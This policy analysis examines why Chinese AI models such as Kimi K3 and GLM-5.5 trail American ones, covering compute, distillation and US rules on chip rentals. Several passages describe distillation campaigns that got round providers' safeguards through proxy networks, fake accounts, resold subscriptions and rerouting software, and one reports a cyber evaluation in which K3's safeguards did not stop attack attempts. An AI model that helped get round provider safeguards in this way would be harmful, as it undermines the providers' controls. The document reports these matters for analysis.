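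The institutes call the evaluation preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and they estimated its overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a path for the attacker. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and it completed one. Given the test's limits, this shows that K3 can break into small, weakly defended networks once it has initial access.

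### Why K3 can be close in coding and far behind in cyber

Small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. Suppose that each of the 32 steps succeeds with the same probability p and a single failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing the attack is then p³². A model that completes 10 per cent of attempts needs p = 0.931, and one that completes 65 per cent, the average of the two best American models, needs p = 0.987. The two models would differ by less than six percentage points on a test of single steps. Real steps vary in difficulty and models can retry them, so this calculation is only an illustration.

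An independent test by the AI security company Irregular supports the same conclusion. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 did well on short technical tasks and was the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. But it solved none of the hardest tasks, which require finding new vulnerabilities in real software. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with cybersecurity knowledge than with staying reliable and efficient over long operations.

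Task length can't be the whole explanation, because in Moonshot's own results K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE Marathon, a test of long programming tasks. Scoring also matters, since a website with minor faults can still win a user's vote, but an exploit that fails at the last stage gives the attacker no control. K3 earned its 32 per cent on ExploitBench entirely from the earlier stages.

The American models were also tested under different conditions in the two comparisons. The institutes switched off the models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so the cyber results include abilities that ordinary customers can't use. Moonshot compared K3 with Fable 5 as customers get it, including the requests that went to the weaker model, so the coding results understate how far K3 trails the strongest American systems.

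Training data may explain some of the rest. Programming tasks with automatic tests are plentiful, while working exploits for modern browsers are rare. If K3 learned from Claude's answers, as Kratsios alleges, those answers would have included few exploits, because the public versions of Claude refuse many requests for them.

Dangerous capabilities matter more to a supplier club than average performance, and in July the American lead was wider in those capabilities than in the overall rankings.

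### Kimi K3.1 Pro and plans for K4

On 23 October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3 but more post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes substantially more reinforcement learning, run jointly over hundreds of kinds of tasks. This was practical for a company short of top chips because it improved the model without repeating the first stage of training. Much of reinforcement learning also consists of generating answers, which even H20s do well.

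The upgrade, K3.1 Pro, came close to the leading American models for a few weeks. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. K3.1 Pro cost $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3 did at launch. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

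EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that by 4 December the model's score on the same index was about 46 to 47, some 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models. The score evidently fell because Artificial Analysis changed its tests, so only gaps measured on the same day are comparable. Moonshot's best model was 3 points behind the leader in July, 3 points behind in October and 11 to 12 behind in December. Anthropic and OpenAI had released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in between, though harder tests may also have widened the gap.

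Cyber tests of K3.1 Pro will be harder to interpret than those of K3. Maier reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights. Low scores may therefore reflect the company's choice as well as any lag. Reducing the ability makes sense for an open-weight model, because users can remove safeguards that only make the model refuse requests. But others could restore some of the ability with further training.

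Two of The Information's unnamed sources say that Moonshot is already discussing K4, which would be significantly larger than K3, and that the company needs more Blackwells to train it. That is plausible, because a model with twice as many active parameters, trained on twice as many tokens, would take four times the compute. The 20,000 Hoppers that could train K3 in about four weeks would need more than three and a half months to train such a model. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company told The Information that training frontier models on Chinese chips was difficult or impossible, and that buyers had to wait months for those chips.

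In early November Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data centre about leasing 8,000 or more GPUs, according to a CNBC report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Moonshot wanted them mainly for inference but also asked about training. American law still allowed such leases (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*), but the new rule on large rentals took effect two weeks later.

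## GLM-5.5: delayed after limits on rented chips and distillation

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil, and from 19 November a US rule restricted the rental of large amounts of computing power abroad. Distillation and rented computing power are both ways round the chip controls. Also in November, Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, missed its planned release. These events are the closest thing so far to an experiment on how much Chinese developers depend on each route.

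### What distillation transfers

Engineers call the stronger model in distillation the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. A developer that can reach the teacher only over the internet works in three steps:

1. It sends the teacher a large number of prompts, such as programming tasks or mathematics problems.
2. It collects the answers and discards the bad ones, for example by running code against tests.
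3. It trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers, one token at a time.

The third step adjusts the student's parameters to minimise

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability that the student gives to that token. This is the same calculation as in ordinary training on text, except that the text now consists of good answers to questions the developer chose. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are worth more, because the student can then learn the steps as well as the result.

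Distillation saves compute mainly because the student doesn't have to find the answers itself. Under the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1, a model writes 16 answers to a question and learns from the difference between right and wrong ones. If it can solve a problem only once in a thousand attempts, the chance that all 16 answers are wrong is

0.999¹⁶ ≈ 98 per cent

and in that case it learns nothing from them. A teacher that solves the problem half the time supplies a correct solution after two attempts on average. DeepSeek compared the two methods in its R1 paper, using a base model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. After large-scale reinforcement learning of its own, the model solved 47.0 per cent of the problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. After fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1, it solved 72.6 per cent.

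The savings from distillation are mostly in post-training, so a developer still needs a strong base model and the chips to train it. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. If those exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 400 billion tokens, or about 1 per cent of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro.

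A model trained by distillation also can't learn skills that the teacher model refuses to demonstrate. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives this as one explanation for K3's score of 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models.

### The evidence that Chinese developers used it

By April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Shanghai developer MiniMax, of distilling their models on a large scale. On 23 April the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios repeated the accusation in a memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department asked American diplomats in a cable to raise the matter with other governments, TechRadar reported.

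The US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made the most detailed accusation on 8 September, in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) on distillation that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They described developers sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk and sending requests through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that hide where a request comes from. They also described software that switched to another path when an American company blocked one. The agencies said that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5.

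Anthropic published its own account two days later in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of using proxy networks, fake accounts and exchanges harvested from other users. Alibaba accounted for most of the traffic. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports over 151 million exchanges between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 a day per account, far more than a person could type, though a programming agent can generate hundreds by itself. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports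 that Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, and that OpenAI said users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1. Those models came out in August and September 2025, at least half a year after R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. Few listed models besides GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time for the original V3 and R1. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI itself offers for download. Fable 5 is a more plausible teacher for K3, but Anthropic released it in June and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so its answers could have shaped only the last few weeks of K3's post-training.

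Anthropic's figures count exchanges and suspicious accounts, but the company can't see how the answers were used. The agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software, so some of the answers may have been used for ordinary work. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse, so they have an interest in attributing their rivals' success to copying.

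The agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese AI development goes further than the evidence. They infer it from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns. These show that Chinese companies valued the data, but they don't show how much worse the companies' models would have been without it.

*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the agencies' accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to "high-level scientific and technological self-reliance". The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately add synthetic data to V3's training. Z.ai and Moonshot did not immediately answer questions Reuters asked in November about distillation and their delays.

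Some analysts credit efficiency instead. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had found algorithms that make attention about ten times simpler to compute, because a shortage of chips forced them to look for savings. Anyone can see these savings in the published designs and weights, and distillation can't explain them, because a model's answers don't reveal its architecture. But more efficient attention doesn't give a lab good training examples of how to fix a program or plan a long task. A company can use efficient designs to get more out of its chips and distillation to improve its training data, so evidence for one isn't evidence against the other.

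The best evidence that distillation mattered comes from the Chinese side. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that American safeguards had slowed its work, a claim that reflects poorly on the company. The News International reports that DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that losing distillation entirely would increase their lag from between three and six months to nine months, a difference of three to six months. This is a secondhand report of an internal estimate, and it starts from DeepSeek's own view of its lag, which is shorter than CAISI's.

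### What the November 2026 rule restricts

Since 2009, BIS had not treated computing capacity provided over a network as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they could not import. The new rule narrows this gap by controlling the chips that make the rental possible. As an interim final rule, it took effect before the public could comment.

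The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to give a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers indirect access and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The bureau will review applications case by case, so the rule isn't a ban.

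According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for single chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

*GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. At the speed DeepSeek reported for V3, training that model on 750 Hopper chips would have taken about five months. Turning V3 into R1 would have taken eight days. The training run estimated above for Kimi K3 would take two years on the same chips. The threshold therefore blocks pretraining of a modern flagship model but allows a good deal of post-training.

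Splitting a rental across several data centres would not avoid the limit if they share resources and balance work between them, because the limit also applies to such linked sites as a group. Renting 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites might stay within the limit. That would be of little use for training one large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly, but it could work for serving users, because each site can run its own copy of the model.

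The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. An American cloud provider can therefore keep building in Johor, while a local operator has to apply for a licence. The separate limit on serving Chinese customers still applies to the American provider.

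Another exception covers commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. This matters to companies such as ByteDance, but compliance is hard to check because the same chips can train a language model. BIS expects data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. It also threatens import restrictions or tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

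Not everything changed on 19 November:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Licences for new chip supplies to data centres that serve Chinese companies above the threshold, and for the five countries |
| 19 December 2026 | End of a 30-day exemption for certain shipments already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Last day for public comments |
| 17 February 2027 | End of the 90 days in which data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence |

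A data centre that served a Chinese company before the rule could therefore continue for three months. After that, a data centre without a licence faces "future export restrictions", so an operator that depends on new Nvidia chips has a strong reason to comply early. Morrison Foerster also says that BIS makes contestable claims about whether some earlier rentals were lawful, which gives operators another reason to be cautious.

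How strict the licensing is will depend on politics. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), although the Commerce Department will administer it. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised Commerce for acting late against Megaspeed. On the day BIS issued the rule, President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. Because licences would be reviewed case by case, he could relax the limits as part of a trade deal without changing the rule's text.

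### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that both companies were in difficulty. In the version carried by The Business Times, two people said Z.ai had missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters. One of them said this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Z.ai had then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but this person thought the new rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

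The rule can hardly explain the missed November date. It had been in force for less than two weeks when the month ended, and existing rentals could continue until February. Operators may have withdrawn earlier because they expected the rule, but Reuters' source attributed the existing delay to the safeguards and said only that the rule might cause a further one. The model's size may also have contributed, since GLM-5.5 has four times as many parameters as the model underlying Z.ai's latest release, and large training runs often take longer than planned even without outside interference.

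Z.ai adapted by building on a model it already had, with 750 billion parameters, and released the result as GLM-5.4 on 23 November. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, a claim that still needs outside testing. Reusing a base model saves compute, as it did for Moonshot a month earlier with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it limits later gains, which depend partly on what the base model learned. GLM-5.4 may have kept customers supplied, but Z.ai evidently still wanted the larger model.

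Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it trains on chips rented abroad. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. K3 came out in July 2026, so in that case Kimi K4 would arrive around mid-2027.

Longer gaps between releases increase the average lag even if each new model comes out as close to the frontier as the last one did. Suppose every Moonshot flagship comes out five months behind the American frontier, as K3 did, and the frontier advances steadily. With six months between releases, Moonshot's lag grows from five months to 11 before the next model arrives, averaging eight. With 12 months between releases, it grows from five months to 17, averaging 11. Other Chinese developers could reduce the national lag by releasing models in between. The figures also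 assume that the next model still comes out only five months behind after a longer wait, which is optimistic if Moonshot lacks the chips to train it.

The rule appears to have affected rentals before the February deadline. Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The News International. The Business Times reports that by late November, Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and renting a B300 chip cost $7.19 an hour, 7 per cent less than a month earlier. At that price, Moonshot's $150 million would rent about 2,400 B300s for a year, more than seven times the threshold. The fall in price is consistent with a loss of Chinese demand, but a one-month change could have other causes.

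Moonshot is also looking for replacement capacity. Constantin reports that it has stepped up its search in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Moonshot still couldn't legally rent enough chips in Europe for a large training run, because the limit on serving Chinese companies applies there too. Before the rule, it discussed 8,000 GPUs with a European data centre. If those are at least as fast as H100s, they are more than ten times the threshold. The new rental limit doesn't cover Chinese chips, but they are scarce. Z.ai is further along and has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips.

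Sources for distillation were easier to replace. As OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their safeguards, Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases had made them attractive substitutes. So even if two companies protect their models, a Chinese developer can still distill another company's models if they are similarly capable and easier to copy. The safeguards can still cause delay, because the substitutes may be less useful for training in some fields and Moonshot has to spend time changing its data collection.

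### How to separate the two causes

The November reports suggest that limits on rented chips and distillation both contributed to the delays, but they can't show how much each did. Nearly all the details come from unnamed people in one Reuters report, which the other outlets largely repeat. Cornelißen also stresses that the information comes from insiders, and people close to a late model have a reason to blame Washington rather than their own engineering. The predictions for 2027 depend on how many licences BIS grants. Losing distillation also makes a shortage of rented compute worse, because a developer with fewer good examples from a teacher model has to generate more of its own, which takes chips.

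Z.ai and Moonshot differ in useful ways, however. Z.ai has some Chinese chips of its own and has reportedly already lost time to the safeguards. Moonshot depends more on foreign chips and has found new models to distil. Their results in 2027 should diverge according to which loss matters more:

| Observation in 2027 | If lost distillation matters more | If lost rentals matter more |
|---|---|---|
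| Release dates | GLM-5.5 stays late despite Z.ai's own data centre | K4 slips further than GLM-5.5, mainly after 17 February |
| Model size | New models are as large as planned but weaker than their size suggests | Developers postpone large models or reuse old ones |
| Coding and agentic tests | The lag grows most in skills that American models used to teach | The lag grows across all fields |
| Cyber tests | Little change, because the teachers already refused such requests | The lag grows here too |
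| Effect of new US licences | Releases stay slow | Release intervals shorten again |

The cyber tests could be especially informative, because the safeguards against distillation took away few cyber examples that Chinese developers could previously collect. But a developer can deliberately weaken a model's cyber ability before publishing it, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. Evaluators would need to test a model that hasn't been weakened this way, or test another skill that American companies also block.

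Release dates alone could also mislead. If K4 appears on time, Moonshot may have obtained a licence, found enough Chinese chips or used smuggled ones, and each would mean something different for the rule. A late K4 could reflect ordinary training problems. Evidence about the hardware would help to distinguish these cases, and could come from the company or from traces in the model's weights like those that Unemployment Labs found in V4. Licence decisions would help too, but BIS normally keeps individual ones confidential. Researchers may therefore have to infer access to chips from rental prices, the tenants of Southeast Asian data centres and the price of Nvidia servers inside China. Server prices there should rise if companies that used to rent abroad start buying smuggled chips instead.

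## What the six cases show about the cause of the lag

The table compares the six cases. Each lag is measured at the model's release.

| Case | Source of compute | Could a supplier club close it? | How certain the hardware is | What the model achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Reduced Nvidia chips (H800), bought legally | Yes for new sales, no for chips already delivered | Fairly certain for the training runs | R1 came out one to four months behind |
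| Qwen | Nvidia chips, some probably rented in Southeast Asia | Rentals yes, if host states cooperate | Uncertain: no record links a chip to a model | Qwen3.7-Max came out five to six months behind |
| DeepSeek V4 | Probably Blackwells, either smuggled or rented | Only in part, because one run needs few chips | Chip type probable, origin unknown | About eight months behind |
| Huawei's Pangu models | Ascends, many with foreign dies and memory | Only by restricting tools, dies and memory | Fairly certain, though Huawei is the source | About four to seven months behind in Huawei's own tests |
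| Kimi K3 | Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud, perhaps also Blackwells | Only in part | Nvidia probable, types and location disputed | About five months behind |
| GLM-5.5 | Apparently rented chips, plus some Chinese ones | Rentals yes, Chinese chips no | Uncertain | Missed its November 2026 release |

No developer has yet shown that it trained a leading model on Chinese chips alone. The food-delivery company Meituan has come closest. In June 2026 it released LongCat-2.0 (Shen, 2026, *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*). The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Meituan says it trained the model from scratch on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips, which processed over a trillion tokens a day (杨, 2026, *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*).

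*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) finds this technically plausible. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters per token, so training it on 35 trillion tokens took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, almost the same as V4-Pro. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800, which suggests they were Huawei's older Ascend 910B or something similar. If they were 910Bs, some of the dies may have come from TSMC. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 1.7 million chip-days, roughly ten times Unemployment Labs' estimate for V4-Pro on Blackwells.

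LongCat's performance is less impressive than its size. It scores near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nemotron 3 Ultra on independent benchmarks, well below the leading models. Meituan reports a stronger result on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, with a score of 59.5, slightly above GPT-5.5's 58.6.

### How much compute each country has

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one. The absolute numbers are rougher. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate were about a third of China's compute and 3 per cent of the world's at the end of 2025, when China had about 2 million H100-equivalents and the world about 22 million. The United States had about 16 million if the 72 per cent share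 already applied.

These shares are based on where the chips are, but the users may be in other countries. China's 10 per cent does not include the Blackwells that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia. American companies also own many chips abroad. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The compute gap between individual developers can be wider than the gap between countries. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to companies other than the frontier labs, so national totals are a poor guide to what any one developer has. China also divides its smaller total among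 more developers, which leaves each with fewer chips. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three companies at the American frontier and dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. Gul considers the larger number a strength, because China would stay in the race even if one or two of its companies failed.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, an increase of about 75 per cent in a little over a year. New computing capacity worldwide has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Horinger is growing too slowly to keep the ratio constant, though a single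 site can't establish a national trend.

### A simple model of the lag

The formula given earlier for the lag covers only compute, but developers also get more from their chips each year because algorithms improve. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use them. Suppose that the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and that both sides' effective compute grows G-fold a year. The follower is then where the leader was L years ago, when the leader had R times less than it has today. So G^L = R, and

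L = ln R / ln G

where ln is the natural logarithm. CSIS cites estimates from early 2025 that compute was growing 4.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which makes G = 4.6 × 3 = 13.8. With a tenfold gap,

L = ln 10 / ln 13.8 ≈ 0.88 years, or 10.5 months

Compute may now be growing more slowly. Multiplying the 2.5-fold growth in new capacity by the same threefold gain in efficiency gives G = 7.5. That is probably too low for the leading developers, since Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. The table shows results for both rates.

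| Assumption | Lag in months if G = 13.8 | Lag in months if G = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sevenfold gap that stays constant | 8.9 | 11.6 |
| Tenfold gap that stays constant | 10.5 | 13.7 |
| Twentyfold gap that stays constant | 13.7 | 17.8 |
| Follower's compute doubles relative to the leader's | 3.2 less | 4.1 less |
| New methods reach the follower half a year late | 2.5 more | 3.3 more |
| Follower's compute stops growing | 7.0 more each year | 5.5 more each year |

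As in the earlier formula, a constant ratio means a constant lag. Even a large change in the ratio moves the lag by only a few months, because the leader passes through each doubling so quickly. If the follower's effective compute grows H-fold a year instead of G-fold, the lag after *t* years is

L = (ln R + t × ln(G/H)) / ln G

A follower with a fixed number of chips still benefits from better algorithms, so H = 3. The lag then grows by ln 4.6 / ln 13.8 = 0.58 years, or seven months, each year.

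Distillation is the model's most important omission. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* contains a tentative guess that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by "several times". A threefold saving would shorten the lag by five months at the higher growth rate. DeepSeek's researchers reportedly expected to fall three to six months further behind without distillation, which at that rate corresponds to a saving of 1.9 to 3.7 times. The two estimates agree fairly well, although both are guesses.

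The model gives a lag of eight months, assuming a tenfold compute gap, methods that arrive half a year late and a threefold saving from distillation. The average lag since 2023 is seven months, according to Epoch. A shortage of compute could therefore plausibly explain the whole lag, though it's easy to choose inputs that match Epoch's figure.

The model fails for R1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and its "speculative guesstimate" for OpenAI's o1 is ten times as many. The model would put R1 more than ten months behind, but the measured lag was one to four months, probably because reasoning models were still so new. Breakthroughs like reasoning models can temporarily cancel the leader's advantage in chips.

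Other omitted factors probably favour the leader. Some innovations save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. American companies can also use more copies of better models to speed up their research, which would increase the lag even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

### Why followers reach old levels and leaders reach new ones

The idea that efficiency will let Chinese developers overtake the leaders overlooks that the leaders become more efficient too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the argument formally. A developer spends *i* dollars on compute. Hardware prices determine how many operations that buys, f_h(i), and algorithms determine the performance those operations produce:

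p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, with two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper. Training a program to recognise images in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. A company with a large budget benefits from this as much as anyone, so it reaches a new level of performance while smaller companies reach its previous one.

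DeepSeek V3 is an example of the access effect. It outperformed the original GPT-4 with about a sixth of the compute, but by then American developers had moved on. The access effect also limits what a chip ban can prevent. If the follower is tenfold behind and its compute never grows again, threefold annual gains in efficiency still bring it to today's frontier after

ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

By then the leader is 2.1 years further on. This lag excludes China from the moving frontier, but it only delays China in reaching any particular capability, such as writing a working exploit.

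According to Pilz and colleagues, the leader's advantage shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a more accurate one would add little. Some office work may be near a similar ceiling. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of the AI measurement company Larridin, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle around 75 per cent of the engineering tasks it tracks "reasonably well", at a fifth of the cost of American ones. Pilz and colleagues say the advantage grows when leaders increase their spending faster than others or keep their methods secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

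Since then, the flow of published methods has partly reversed. Chinese companies now release many of the best open-weight models, along with papers explaining how they work. American developers can use the ideas in those papers with more chips.

### What the lag would be without the controls

A shortage of compute can explain the lag even if the controls didn't cause the shortage. The United States was already ahead before the controls had much effect. Every frontier model in Epoch AI's record is American, and the record begins in 2023, when Chinese companies could still buy H800s for most of the year. Because it starts after the first rule of October 2022, it can't be used to directly compare the lag before and after that rule. CSIS cites reporting by The Information that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while the A800 and H800 were on sale, because these chips were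 good enough.

Britain, France, Japan and South Korea faced no American chip ban, but none of them has produced a frontier model since 2023 either. Access to chips isn't enough if no company can afford hundreds of thousands of them.

Chinese developers have much less money than their American rivals. *US vs China*, a website that draws on Stanford's AI Index, puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The Chinese figure evidently omits much of what large companies spend themselves, since Alibaba alone plans to invest over $53 billion in three years. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, which reports that plan, attributes the shortage of compute to both export controls and limited capital. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI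 and Anthropic combined. The chip shortage explains part of this revenue gap, because companies can't sell services they lack the chips to run. Moonshot, for example, had to suspend new subscriptions within days of releasing K3.

Talent probably explains less of the lag than money does. DeepSeek reached the frontier of AI research with a team educated almost entirely in China. Still, *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

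In 2024, know-how and data may have mattered as much as chips. In the model above, the fourfold penalty that Liang, DeepSeek's founder, attributed to weaker methods and data that year is worth

ln 4 / ln 13.8 ≈ 0.53 years, or 6.3 months

even if both sides have the same chips. The penalty has probably shrunk since, because V3 and later models introduced methods that American researchers have copied.

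### The strongest case that the controls cause the lag

Prices are the best evidence that the controls matter. Smuggled Nvidia chips sell at a premium in China, and the documents on Moonshot's B300 rental in Qingyang imply about four and a half times the American rate. If Chinese developers lacked only money, the chips would cost about the same there as elsewhere. Buyers would hardly pay so much more if they could get enough compute legally. Blablová and Rahman also expect Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them.

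The controls may have been effective even though the lag stayed stable. As the controls tightened, Chinese developers also became more skilled and made more use of distillation and rented chips. Without the controls, these gains might have closed the gap.

Defenders also expect the effect to grow. McGuire argues that China's shortage will get worse because its demand for compute is growing exponentially. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap with the United States may be "actually widening", according to *Keeping up with the GPTs*. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while Huawei's output is likely to fall further behind Nvidia's. This construction may only be starting to affect the models.

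Anthropic, which campaigns for tighter controls, attributes the American and allied lead in compute to innovation and the export controls that protect it. But it concedes that Chinese models are "not far behind", which complicates its argument.

Some of the premium on H200s in 2026 came from Beijing's own restrictions, which complicates the evidence from prices. According to Tom's Hardware, regulators require Chinese customers to use inside China any H200s they order, while Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. A company that obeys both rules can hardly use an H200, though Beijing later allowed limited purchases. Beijing's restrictions don't explain the premium on Blackwells, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

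### The strongest case that they matter little

After four years of controls, the countries that dominate the supply of chips have only a modest lead in models. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate a group they call G7+ as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure but at parity with China in models. This rating overlooks that Chinese models are months behind, and further behind in cyber capabilities. Even so, the lead is surprisingly small for a sevenfold advantage in compute.

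Leaks in the controls explain part of this. Smuggling had raised China's total compute from about 1.2 million H100-equivalents to nearly 1.9 million by the end of 2025. Under the model above, stopping all smuggling would have lengthened the lag by about two months, or by one to four months across Epoch's range of estimates. But perfect enforcement would also have slowed the growth of Chinese compute, and the effect would have increased every year.

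Inventing new algorithms may also depend less on compute than supporters of the controls assume. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are therefore unlikely to slow it much in rival states. But it finds that limiting compute to between a tenth and a hundredth of what frontier models used in 2025 could have an effect.

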